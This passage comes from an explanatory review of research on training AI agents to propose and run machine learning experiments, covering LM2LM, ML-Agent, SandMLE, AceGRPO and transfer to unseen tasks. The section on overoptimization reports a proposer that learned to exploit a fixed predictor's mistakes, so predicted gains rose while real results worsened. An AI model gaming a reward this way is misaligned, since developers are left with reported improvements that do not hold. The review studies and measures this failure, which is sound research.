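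Eight models evaluated each pair in both orders. They chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. In the remaining pairs, their choices changed with the order. In a pilot with ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, 61% of choices matched the authors' direction.

Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as the correct answer, because more than one response to the same results can be reasonable. One of their examples is the trained proposer described earlier, whose average reward rose while its best reward didn't and whose ideas became simpler. GPT-OSS 120B chose the authors' direction, which was to improve the system that implements the ideas so that it could handle more complex ones. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the training objective instead. Only further experiments could show which would work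 better.

A model could also do badly on two other tests by having unusual ideas that would have worked. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models came close on broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches.

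Good evidence does not guarantee a good decision either. *ForeSci* (2026), a benchmark of 500 forward-looking decisions about AI research, reports cases in which the quality of an agent's decision does not match the quality of its evidence.

### How ideas fare once someone carries them out

Even careful expert opinion is a weak substitute for results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human expert or an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the projects from 1 to 10. An earlier group had scored the same ideas before anyone tried them.

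| Source of idea | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness after the experiments | Overall score before | Overall score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Language model | 6.00 | 4.13 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas before researchers tried them, but lost that lead afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did, although the difference in the final scores isn't statistically significant. Most scores given before the experiments correlated only weakly with those given afterward.

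Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop, since reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. In six projects, researchers replaced a human evaluation the model had proposed with a cheaper automatic one, but the result held without those six. Before the experiments, reviewers had often assumed a method would work. Afterward, they could see how it performed and noticed missing baselines and high computing costs.

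The model dates from 2024 and all the ideas were about prompting, so current models may do better. The weakness of the early scores matters more for training, because a developer who used such scores as rewards could train a model to write appealing proposals for methods that don't work.

### Where the improvement comes from

None of these measurements can show that outcome rewards improve judgment, because the developers of the leading models don't disclose how much such rewards contributed to training. Opus 5.5 may choose experiments better than GPT-5.2 because of these rewards, but a larger model, better training data or practice on mathematics and code could have the same effect. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the rise may be a by-product of general progress, and that companies may not yet be training for this kind of judgment directly.

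Some of the measured judgment doesn't depend on the model's weights. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier rose when it did more reasoning. In one setup, the scaffold required it to keep generating tokens during an experiment until it reached 200,000 or the experiment finished. It then often wrote down numerical predictions and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times its multiplier in the standard scaffold, although the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement.

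A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on outcome rewards. Both versions would act as the Researcher on new tasks, with the same Coder and the same amount of reasoning. The test would also need to check which experiments the trained model had stopped proposing, because avoiding ideas that the Coder can't build would look like better judgment.

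## Can outcome rewards teach a model which experiments to propose?

When Si and colleagues trained a proposer on the results of its own ideas, its average reward rose but its best reward didn't, and it increasingly proposed ideas that were easy to build. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a proposer with LM2LM, a method in which a second model predicts the result of almost every experiment and only a few are actually run. This improved both the average and the best result on tasks that had given no reward during training.

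Each task specifies a small language model, the amount of text to train it on and a reference configuration, the standard recipe for that model. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, reads this description and a list of earlier experiments, then suggests a change to the architecture, the optimizer or the training objective. The builder, GPT-6 Astra, turns the suggestion into code. The gain is the reference model's loss minus the new model's loss, so a positive gain is an improvement. Training updates only the proposer's weights, so a higher gain can't come from better coding.

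### The price of a real reward

A model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 GPU-hours to train on 8 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning with 100 updates, 32 prompts per update and 8 proposals per prompt would need results for 25,600 proposals. Lin and colleagues calculate that training a model for each one would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

This estimate uses one of their larger models. The 300 experiments they ran to collect past records averaged 14 GPU-hours each. At that average, the total would fall to about 360,000 GPU-hours, which is still far too much for most research groups.

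LM2LM needed only 200 real experiments. It used GPT-6 Sol to predict the outcomes of the rest. GPT-6 Sol reads the task, the proposed change and a list of past experiments with their measured gains, then estimates the gain from the proposed change. Its weights are fixed, so new experiments can affect its estimates only when someone adds them to the list.

### What past experiments add to a prediction

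*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by some of the same researchers, tested how much such a list helps. Its 2,653 experimental records took 171,862 GPU-hours to collect and came from nine environments, each with its own model, budget and evaluation. Six environments involved training language models from scratch, two involved further training on mathematics or code, and one involved making a finished model run faster.

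Claude Opus 5 predicted the gains of experiments whose results it hadn't seen. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and real gains, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship:

| Source of the past records | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Same environment (average of five) | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Other environments (average of five) | 0.63 | 0.73 |

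Within one environment, much of the benefit may come from looking up similar experiments. On one set of OLMo-3 models, taking the median gain of the most similar past experiments gave a correlation of 0.78. Claude reached 0.62 without records of past experiments and 0.90 with them.

Lookup worked much worse across environments, where its average correlation was 0.36. For example, it predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve NanoChat, a small open language model, by 0.018 bits per byte, because Muon-type changes had mostly helped in other environments. (Bits per byte measures how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, and lower is better.) But NanoChat's reference recipe already uses Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Even without past records, Claude predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

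Access to the records mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 models on the OLMo-3 environment, and the worst model with records beat the best model without them. Raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

Better predictions also led to better choices. In simulated searches, the predictor chose three experiments in each of eight rounds. Starting with records from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and records from other environments raised it by 11.6%. These figures average five searches that drew on the same 231 candidates, so they are weak evidence about other environments. Scoring 16 candidates costs about $6, or 5% of the cost of a typical experiment.

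Prediction without past records is still unreliable. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), predictions from the best of five current models explained only about half of the variance in results. The paper also reports that 58 of 66 ideas produced nearly the same result whichever of two models implemented them, which suggests that a predictor can often judge an idea without knowing which model will implement it.

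### From predictions to rewards

The main part of LM2LM's reward is the predicted gain $\hat{g}$, adjusted for the task:

$$r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\hat{g}}{\tau},\,-6,\,6\right)$$

The scale $\tau$ is the larger of the random variation between runs of the reference recipe and the typical spread of predicted gains on that task. Dividing by $\tau$ keeps tasks with large gains from dominating training, and the limits of -6 and 6 keep any single extreme prediction from dominating it.

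A valid new proposal also gets a diversity bonus:

$$b_i = 0.3\,\sigma_G\,\tilde{d}_i$$

Here $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of the predicted rewards in the group. To get $\tilde{d}_i$, LM2LM counts the valid proposals in the group that make the same kind of change, takes the reciprocal of that count, and standardizes the result within the group. This gives unusual changes a positive bonus and common ones a negative bonus. A proposal that repeats an earlier experiment scores one point less than the worst valid new proposal, and a proposal that the builder can't implement scores -6.

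Suppose a group contains five proposals (LM2LM uses eight):

| Proposal | Predicted reward | Diversity bonus | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First learning-rate change | 2.0 | -0.09 | 1.91 |
| Second learning-rate change | 1.0 | -0.09 | 0.91 |
| Attention change | 1.5 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| Repeat of an earlier experiment | Not used | None | -0.09 |
| Impossible to implement | Not used | None | -6.00 |

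The bonus is too small to lift a poor idea above a good one, so it mostly separates ideas with similar predictions.

LM2LM subtracts the group's average from each reward but, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The impossible proposal lowers the average to -0.32, much as a crash does, so the update makes even the repeated experiment slightly more likely.

The predictor scored roughly 25,000 proposals over 96 training steps. After steps 16, 40 and 64, Lin and colleagues ran about 30 to 40 of the proposals it rated highest and added the measured gains to its list. This expanded the list from 100 experiments to 200.

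To create more training prompts without running more experiments, LM2LM partly filled the proposer's lists of past experiments with earlier proposals and their predicted gains, so the proposer often trained on results that nobody had measured.

### Results on new tasks

The ten held-out tasks used the same model families as the training tasks, but different model sizes or training budgets. Seven involved ordinary language models, which predict the next token, and three involved diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens. Lin and colleagues made 60 prompts from the first seven tasks by varying the list of earlier experiments. Each proposer made four proposals per prompt, and every valid proposal ran for real. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte:

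| Proposer | Average gain | Best of four | Share that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | -7.94 | 11.39 | 70.4% |
| Untrained Qwen with 300 past records | 4.04 | 16.54 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past records | 6.15 | 11.27 | 29.6% |
| Qwen trained with LM2LM | 17.06 | 23.40 | 39.2% |

A proposal that was invalid or changed nothing counted as zero, so the untrained model would have done better by proposing nothing. Avoiding harmful changes could therefore explain about 8 points of the 25-point rise in the average, but the other 17 required changes that helped. LM2LM also had the highest average on the diffusion tasks.

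The comparison with GPT-6 Sol is much closer when each prompt counts equally. The trained proposer had the higher average on 34 of the 60 prompts (56.7%), or 31 (51.7%) when GPT-6 Sol was given 300 past records. If each model were equally likely to have the higher average on any prompt, the trained proposer would still lead on 34 or more about 18% of the time.

These win rates are much less impressive than the average gain because one model family, Qwen3, accounted for about four fifths of the total gain but only 12 of the 60 prompts. Without Qwen3, LM2LM's average was 4.42, still ahead of the best alternative at 3.09.

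NanoChat lowered the trained proposer's win rate. GPT-6 Sol with past records beat the trained proposer on all 17 NanoChat prompts but on only about 12 of the other 43. The NanoChat losses were small, since the two averages were 0.74 and -1.89, and no method found an improvement much larger than random variation between runs. All 17 prompts came from a single task, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to 17.

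Fine-tuning on past records didn't work nearly as well. Lin and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen to imitate all 300 recorded proposals and another to imitate only the 114 that had helped. The average gain fell from the untrained model's -7.94 to -12.19 and -22.95, respectively, although both copies did slightly better than the untrained model on diffusion tasks. This is probably because imitation teaches the model a change that worked on one task but not where that change fails.

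This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than imitation, because LM2LM had feedback on roughly 25,000 proposals and the fine-tuned models had only a few hundred examples. A fairer comparison would fine-tune Qwen on the proposals the predictor rated highest.

### An unseen model family

To test whether the skill carried over to a new model family, Lin and colleagues removed Qwen3 from the training tasks and the predictor's records, then trained the proposer again. Its average gain on the 12 Qwen3 prompts was 53.72, most of the 67.58 that LM2LM had averaged with Qwen3 included in training. The untrained proposer averaged 3.53, and GPT-6 Sol averaged 20.19, or 21.63 when given records from other families.

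The trained proposer beat GPT-6 Sol on 62.5% of the test prompts, but there were only 12 prompts, from two tasks. The held-out Qwen3 family has a different architecture, but its tasks use the same training text and evaluation as those of the OLMo-3 and Marin families, which stayed in the training set.

Part of the transfer from OLMo-3 to Qwen3 could come from a single optimizer change, orthogonalizing the momentum as Muon does. During the main training run, the share of the proposer's OLMo-3 training proposals with this change rose from 7% to 78%. On held-out prompts, the change helped in 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals that used it and in all of the Qwen3 ones, so a proposer that had learned only this change from OLMo-3 could still do well on Qwen3.

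### When training exploits the predictor's mistakes

Training a model on predicted gains can raise those predictions while lowering the real gains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied it in models trained on predicted human ratings, using a separate fixed model in place of human raters. As training moved a model further from its starting point, its true score, as given by the fixed model, first rose and then fell.

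Lin and colleagues saw a similar failure when they never updated the predictor's first 100 records. The predictor ordered 72% of proposal pairs correctly at step 16 but only 37% by step 128, which is worse than guessing.

The proposals had changed while the predictor stayed the same. Suppose the predictor greatly overrates one bad change, so it always wrongly ranks proposals that use the change above those that don't. It orders all other pairs correctly 75% of the time. If 5% of proposals use the change, the predictor orders about 68% of all pairs correctly. Training rewards the change, so more proposals come to use it. Once half of them do, half of all pairs compare a proposal that uses the change with one that doesn't, and the predictor's accuracy falls to about 38%.

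This happened with a NanoChat change to the number of tokens the model processes before each weight update. The first 100 records contained no example of this change. The predictor gave it a reward of 0.7 to 1.25, but its real reward was about -1.46. With the fixed predictor, the change's share of NanoChat training proposals grew from about 30% to 79% by step 64.

In the corrected version, the first round of real experiments included seven proposals with this change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor then gave the change a reward of -1.66. The proposer took time to respond, so the change's share of proposals rose to 45% by step 24 before falling to 8% by step 64. The correction raised LM2LM's final average on NanoChat from -10.84 to -1.89, but the proposer still had no good idea to replace the bad one.

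The new records themselves improved the predictions. Lin and colleagues had the predictor rank the same proposals from step 96 with each set of records. It ordered 46% of pairs correctly with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

Running the highest-rated proposals targets the errors that training is about to exploit. When Lin and colleagues ran random proposals instead, the first round missed the bad NanoChat change but included an OLMo-3 change that happened to help on one task. The predictor began to reward that change elsewhere, and the change eventually made up 53% of the proposals on held-out OLMo-3 prompts, where it did harm on average.

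Choosing only highly rated proposals has its own weakness, because a good idea that the predictor underrates may never get a real test.

How much the corrections added to the final score is less clear. A version that started with 200 real records and never updated them averaged 14.76, compared with 17.06 for LM2LM. That difference of 2.3 could be mostly luck, since LM2LM's average moved between 17.06 and 19.40 from step 64 to step 128. Most of the improvement over the untrained proposer didn't require updating the records during training.

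### Correcting predictions another way

In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used predicted rewards to train agents that write whole solutions to Kaggle tasks. The predictor was a frozen copy of the untrained agent, so the agent couldn't gain knowledge from a stronger model. They actually ran about 10% of the groups of solutions and used the results to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones. They also gave the groups they had run more weight in the updates, especially when the predictions were poor.

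The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the agents beat on held-out tasks:

| Reward during training | 4-billion-parameter agent | 9-billion-parameter agent | GPU-hours for the larger agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | 9.6 | None |
| Real scores | 15.2 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predicted scores only | 12.9 | 16.1 | 330 |
| Corrected predictions | 16.4 | 21.6 | 349 |

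Training on predicted scores alone produced about 70% of the gain from real scores, at less than a third of the cost. Corrected predictions beat real scores, which is surprising because the paper's theory only shows that both should approach the same optimum. Differences between training runs may explain the gap. Each agent also wrote its own code, so the results can't separate better judgment about which experiments to propose from better coding.

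The fitted curve never decreases, so it can't reverse the order of two proposals. If the predictor ranks a harmful change above a good one, the curve can at most give them the same score, and the right signal must come from the real experiments. Adding results to the predictor's list, as LM2LM does, can reverse the order, but it also lets one misleading result change many later predictions.

### Judgment, recipes or the predictor's preferences?

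LM2LM's proposer mostly had to choose which known techniques suited a given model, which is a fairly narrow kind of decision. For ordinary language models, Lin and colleagues prepared a library of 40 types of change that determined which settings any proposer could alter. The proposer could combine changes, choose numbers and suggest some new variants, but it couldn't change the training data or the model size.

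Choosing well can still take judgment. One entry in the library covers how the learning rate falls at the end of training. In earlier runs, changing this helped in all 15 OLMo-3 experiments but in only one of eight Marin experiments, because Marin's reference recipe already lowers the learning rate to zero. The trained proposer made a similar distinction with the Muon-type optimizer, suggesting it often for OLMo-3 but no longer suggesting it for NanoChat, where it was harmful.

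However, the proposer could have learned a separate recipe for each family name without learning why the recipes differ. A new Qwen3 task whose reference recipe already included the Muon-type optimizer would help test this. A proposer with good judgment would suggest a different improvement, while one that had memorized "use this optimizer on Qwen3" would suggest the optimizer again.

*AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) trained proposers to choose settings for language-model experiments, with rewards taken from a table of past results. Because the rewards are real results, there is no predictor to exploit, and looking them up takes almost no compute. However, the proposer can only choose settings that someone has already tried. In one test, the best setting in the training experiments was the worst one at test time. The proposer did worse, as a memorized recipe would, but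 it beat an older method that had learned fixed preferences among settings. It also recovered quickly when training included experiments that were less misleading.

The main results give only modest support to outcome rewards alone. Reinforcement learning reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's regret from 0.247 to 0.190, on a scale where 0 is the best result found by any method and 1 is the worst. Part of this improvement may come from better execution, since the share of successful calls to the results table rose from 82% to 98%. Regret fell to 0.035 when reinforcement learning followed training on examples of successful searches, some of them written with the best answer already known.

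Guo and colleagues also describe a model that chose a width of 512 from 256, 512 and 1,024 during training, and later chose 640 from 320, 640 and 1,280. They interpret these choices as a general principle of balancing size against cost, but always picking the middle option would give the same answers.

LM2LM's proposer may also have learned GPT-6 Sol's preferences, as can happen whenever a stronger model supplies the reward. The proposer's real gains show that those preferences were often good, but LM2LM is supposed to outperform GPT-6 Sol.

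A selection baseline would show how much the weight updates added. The untrained Qwen would make 16 proposals, and GPT-6 Sol would pick one using the same 200 records. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) tested this kind of selection on 20 machine learning tasks. A model with fixed weights chose among 15 candidates before each experiment, which raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711. Lin and colleagues don't report such a baseline. If selection matched LM2LM, the main benefit of training would have been avoiding the need to generate and rank extra proposals. GPT-6 Sol should also be tested on ranking its own proposals, because judging an idea may be easier for it than thinking of one.

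Judgment also includes learning from results, and each test of LM2LM covered only the next proposal, not a whole research project. A researcher could give the trained proposer the same list of earlier experiments twice, once with the real gains and once with their signs reversed. If its proposals hardly changed, it would be making little use of the results.

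## Do the gains carry over to tasks that gave no reward?

If training improves an agent only on the tasks it trained on, developers have to pay for the training again with every new task. Suppose an agent trained on the competition to recognize diseases in photographs of leaves. Tests of what it learned could lie at increasing distances from that competition:

| Distance | Example |
|---|---|
| New data for the same task | Leaf photographs from another orchard |
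| New task of the same kind | A competition to identify whales |
| New scaffold | The whale competition with different prompts, tools and search procedure |
| New kind of research | Matching the best published result on a problem in biology |
| Problem selection | Deciding which question to study and how to measure success |

The order is approximate, since an unfamiliar scaffold can cause more trouble than an unfamiliar competition.

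Yang and colleagues rewarded each Kaggle agent with its score on the test data, so their results don't show that the gains carry over even to new data. Several other agents have improved on new tasks of the same kind. CUDA Agent wrote fast kernels for unseen programs, the weights ThetaEvolve trained on circle packing helped on two other problems, and LM2LM's proposer kept most of its gain on an unseen model family.

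### Nine training tasks

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on nine machine learning tasks and tested it on ten held-out Kaggle competitions. Each task comes with a working script. The agent can read files, run the script, or describe a change in words for a separate coding model to make. In the runs that supplied the training data, that coding model was the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The 7-billion-parameter agent therefore mainly proposes changes rather than writing whole programs.

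Liu and colleagues first trained their agent to imitate GPT-4o-mini, using 10,000 recorded runs of up to 15 steps on the nine tasks. Agents tend to try the same small edits every time, so before recording the runs, Liu and colleagues had a language model list at least 100 possible improvements. They kept the ones that differed most from each other and put one to three in the prompt at the start of each run. They call training on these runs exploration-enriched fine-tuning.

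Next came reinforcement learning on single steps. A whole run could take 30 minutes, so Liu and colleagues took 10,000 situations from the recorded runs, had the agent choose only the next action in each, and used PPO with this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the action is invalid or causes an error} \\ 0 & \text{if it edits nothing or hits a limit such as memory} \\ \dfrac{m_{t+1}-m_t}{m_{\text{best}}-m_{\text{init}}} & \text{if an edit runs successfully} \end{cases}$$

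$m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$ are the scores before and after the edit, $m_{\text{init}}$ is the original script's score, and $m_{\text{best}}$ is the best human score. If the original accuracy is 0.60 and the best human accuracy is 0.90, an edit that raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.76 earns 0.2.

This reward encourages caution. If an edit has a one-in-ten chance of causing an error, its average reward when it works must exceed 0.11, or the agent would do better to read a file. But reading a file never gets a reward above 0, even if it reveals a problem that the next edit fixes.

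On the ten held-out competitions, the trained agent improved on the original scripts by an average of 15.9%, compared with 1.6% for the untrained model in the same environment. It did better than the untrained model on all ten, but whale identification (73%) and cleaning scanned documents (52%) accounted for 79% of its total improvement. On the other eight, the trained agent's average improvement was 4.2%, compared with 0.2% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues also tested five more competitions, some with audio or medical images, and the trained agent improved the score by less than 1% on four of them.

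The paper describes the agent as comparable to GPT-5, which averaged 14.9% on the ten competitions in the same environment. But GPT-5 did better than the agent on seven of the ten. GPT-5's average is lower mainly because its results on leaf classification were very erratic, with a mean of -45.6% and a standard deviation of 117.

The rewards seem to have produced the transfer. After imitation alone, the improvement on held-out tasks was close to zero. Adding reinforcement learning on three, six and nine tasks raised it to about 3%, 6% and 16%. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning improved scores on familiar tasks by 13% but lowered them on held-out tasks by 12%, possibly because the model had learned methods specific to the familiar tasks.

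These gains probably depend less on execution than those of most Kaggle agents, because every task starts from a working script and another model writes the code. They may still reflect fairly simple judgment. In a recorded run on the scanned documents, the original script trained its network for only five passes through the data. The agent trained it for longer and changed the optimizer. When it then cut the learning rate to a tenth, the error rose from 0.084 to 0.262, so it undid that change. Trying standard settings one at a time and keeping those that help is a recipe that works on many tasks. Liu and colleagues report average gains rather than rates of valid submissions, so fewer failed edits could also explain part of the improvement.

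### Small synthetic tasks

SandMLE, the method in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, makes training on whole runs practical by shrinking the data. Programs took an average of 196 seconds on the original competitions and 14 seconds on SandMLE's synthetic tasks, which have 50 to 200 examples each.

Language models build these tasks from 60 MLE-bench competitions. One model moves a competition's structure to a new setting. For example, it turned a competition about wildlife photographs into one about road damage in blurred images from a moving car. A second model writes a program that generates the images and labels them by a hidden rule, such as one based on edges and contrast. It also runs several simple solutions to set the medal thresholds. Other models write the grader and the instructions. After automatic checks, 848 tasks remained for training and 64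 for validation.

The reward for a run adds up to 1:

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in the required format | 0.1 |
| Valid submission | 0.3 |
| Better than the median threshold | 0.1 |
| Bronze threshold | 0.2 more |
| Silver threshold | 0.2 more |
| Gold threshold | 0.1 more |

Solution quality accounts for 60% of the maximum reward, so crashes dominate the signal less than they did for Yang and colleagues' agents. Training also ignores any run in which a program exceeds the 90-second limit, instead of penalizing it. This removes one pressure toward quick solutions. But with so few examples, the agent gets little practice deciding when a large dataset justifies a slow method.

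The developers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, then tested them on the 22 real competitions in MLE-bench Lite, none of which had been used to create the synthetic tasks. In the scaffold used for training, medals rose from three to five for the 8-billion model, from four to five for the 14-billion model and from three to six for the 30-billion model. Copies trained instead to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on the 60 original competitions won three, four and five medals, respectively.

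The developers also tested the two larger models in scaffolds that the models hadn't trained in. In AIRA, the scaffold from Toledo and colleagues, medals rose from two to five for the 14-billion-parameter model and from four to six for the 30-billion-parameter one. In AIDE, they rose from six to seven for the smaller model and stayed at three for the larger.

A further test used 62 competitions from MLE-Dojo, where the score is the average percentage of human competitors that the agent beat. If a failed task counts as zero, dividing this score by the share of valid submissions gives the average quality of the valid ones:

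| Model and scaffold | Valid submissions | Score | Score per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, MLE-Agent | 27% to 40% | 9.6 to 12.6 | 35 to 31 |
| 30B, MLE-Agent | 71% to 84% | 29.1 to 38.6 | 41 to 46 |
| 14B, AIDE | 74% to 76% | 37.7 to 37.9 | 51 to 50 |
| 30B, AIDE | 60% to 77% | 26.0 to 28.7 | 44 to 37 |

The overall score rose in every case, but the average quality of valid submissions rose in only one, so most of the improvement on these competitions looks like better execution. That average can fall even if the agent got better at every task, though, because the tasks on which it newly succeeds are probably harder.

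### More valid submissions or better ones?

*AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on real competitions. The training set was MLE-Dojo's collection minus 68 competitions that also appear in MLE-bench, which left 134.

Their method trains on single steps, as ML-Agent's does, but the starting points come from the agent's own attempts. A program that crashes becomes a debugging exercise, and one that runs becomes an exercise in improvement. The method favors exercises with a high learnability potential, which is roughly

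$$P = \sigma\,(1-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from the latest group of attempts at that exercise.

| Rewards from eight attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four at 0 and four at 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Four at 0.5 and four at 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| All 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

This avoids spending experiments on exercises that are hopeless or already mastered. It also favors exercises on which the agent sometimes crashes over ones on which every attempt works but some solutions are better, so it may push training toward execution. (A cap on the standard deviation limits this effect.)

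On MLE-bench Lite, valid submissions rose from 85% to 100% and medals from 27% to 52%. If the same share of valid submissions had won medals as before, the medal rate would have reached only 32%. The increase in valid submissions therefore explains about 5 points of the 24-point gain, and better submissions explain the other 19.

Better execution may also have contributed to those 19 points. The trained agent needed an average of 3.7 steps to produce a valid submission, down from 18.5, so it had more of its 12 hours left for improvements. But its first valid submission already won a medal 27% of the time, compared with 11% before training.

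*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes training on a much larger set of 5,758 tasks. The models first imitated 26,259 examples of successful work from stronger models. Reinforcement learning followed, with advantages that favor the best attempts, much as in TTT-Discover. The same calculation on MLE-bench Lite, with each model in the same scaffold before and after training, gives:

| Trained model | Valid submissions | Medals | Medals per valid submission |
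|---|---|---|---|
| SandMLE, 8B | 68% to 64% | 14% to 23% | 20% to 36% |
| SandMLE, 14B | 73% to 77% | 18% to 23% | 25% to 29% |
| SandMLE, 30B | 68% to 100% | 14% to 27% | 20% to 27% |
| AceGRPO, 30B | 85% to 100% | 27% to 52% | 32% to 52% |
| *Frontis-MA1*, 30B | 79% to 98% | 35% to 53% | 44% to 54% |
| *Frontis-MA1*, 35B | 89% to 98% | 39% to 61% | 44% to 62% |

The values in the last column rose for all six models, which is fairly good evidence that training improved more than execution. For SandMLE's models, the changes are only a few medals. The Frontis-MA1 gains combine the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

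Training on outcome rewards alone doesn't always beat imitation. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their original model on 14,000 examples from AceGRPO's training run, it won medals in 36% of cases. A model trained with ordinary GRPO for as many steps as AceGRPO won medals in 35%.

### Transfer from imitation

*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) shows how much can carry over without reinforcement learning. The researchers had GPT-5 invent research tasks based on public datasets, write the code for them and repair it when it failed. Of 1,000 topics, 555 became working tasks. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times. The researchers filtered about 34,000 recorded runs by score and length, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the 17,000 that remained. They used scores from GPT-5's experiments to choose training runs, but the smaller models never learned from the results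 of their own experiments.

These models improved on two sets of research tasks that they hadn't trained on. On MLGym, which includes many reinforcement learning problems, the overall score rose by 6% to 9%. On MLAgentBench, which uses a different scale, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.13 to 0.42. Overlap with the training tasks is unlikely to explain these gains. Cai, Saeidi and Behl found no eight-word sequence shared between the training and test task descriptions, and only six of the 555 training tasks closely resembled a test task.

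Much of the improvement seems to be in persistence and recovery from errors. The untrained models usually failed by repeating ineffective edits until they ran out of steps. After training, the most common failure was a submission in the wrong format.

Imitation transferred much less well in the studies with fewer tasks. Imitation training on ML-Agent's nine tasks produced almost no held-out gain, and on SandMLE's 60 it added only one or two medals, for one of three models. The imitated models also ranged in quality from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, so the difference can't be attributed to task variety alone. But ML-Agent's held-out gains from reinforcement learning also grew with the number of tasks. A direct comparison would train one model by imitation and another by outcome rewards on the same 555 tasks. Cai, Saeidi and Behl suggest reinforcement learning on those tasks as a next step.

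### Transfer from memory

Experience can also carry over as saved text and code. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested five agents with fixed weights on series of three to five related tasks, allowing 30 minutes for most tasks. The agent kept its conversation and files from earlier tasks in one condition and started each task afresh in the other.

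A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with retained experience led by 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead.

Most of the early lead came from making a valid submission sooner. An agent's score is zero until its first valid submission, and retained experience cut the average time to that submission by up to nine minutes, depending on the agent. Agents that started afresh eventually scored between 70 and 81, so if about a third of them had no valid submission after seven and a half minutes, that alone could produce a 24-point gap. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of the first valid submission, retained experience gave none of the five agents an advantage.

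In one series of tasks, Qin and colleagues gave agents a memory containing written lessons from either related or unrelated earlier tasks. For two of the four agents tested, the unrelated lessons improved the final result about as much as the related ones.

In a short test, a head start could therefore look like better research. AceGRPO's results are more encouraging, because the untrained model's medal rate mostly leveled off within six hours while the trained model's kept rising for all 12 hours. But AceGRPO's starting model was much weaker than Qin and colleagues' agents and had more to learn. Neither study compares memory with weight updates on the same tasks.

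### Overlap and lost abilities

Removing competitions that appear in both the training and test sets doesn't guarantee that the remaining test competitions are new to the model. The original training data for Qwen models probably included public solutions to many Kaggle competitions. The model had the same advantage before reinforcement learning, so a before-and-after comparison is still informative, but the agent may partly be learning to make better use of those solutions. Competitions that opened after the model's original training would be a better test.

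MLE-Dojo and MLE-bench share many competitions, and the SandMLE paper doesn't establish that its 62 MLE-Dojo test tasks were all absent from the 60 starting points for its synthetic training data. This is a smaller problem, because even if some tasks overlapped, the agent would have seen the type of problem in training but not the actual data.

Training can also damage abilities that the agent already had. The clearest case is SandMLE's imitation baseline, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Claude's runs in one scaffold. In another scaffold, MLE-Agent, its rate of valid submissions fell from 71% to 18%, while the rate for the model trained with rewards rose to 84%. Imitation had probably made the baseline dependent on one format.

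The main tests of these agents involve machine learning and data analysis, so they can't show whether training harmed writing, mathematics or the ability to follow ordinary instructions. Running standard tests of those skills before and after training would take little compute compared with the training.

### The farthest transfer so far

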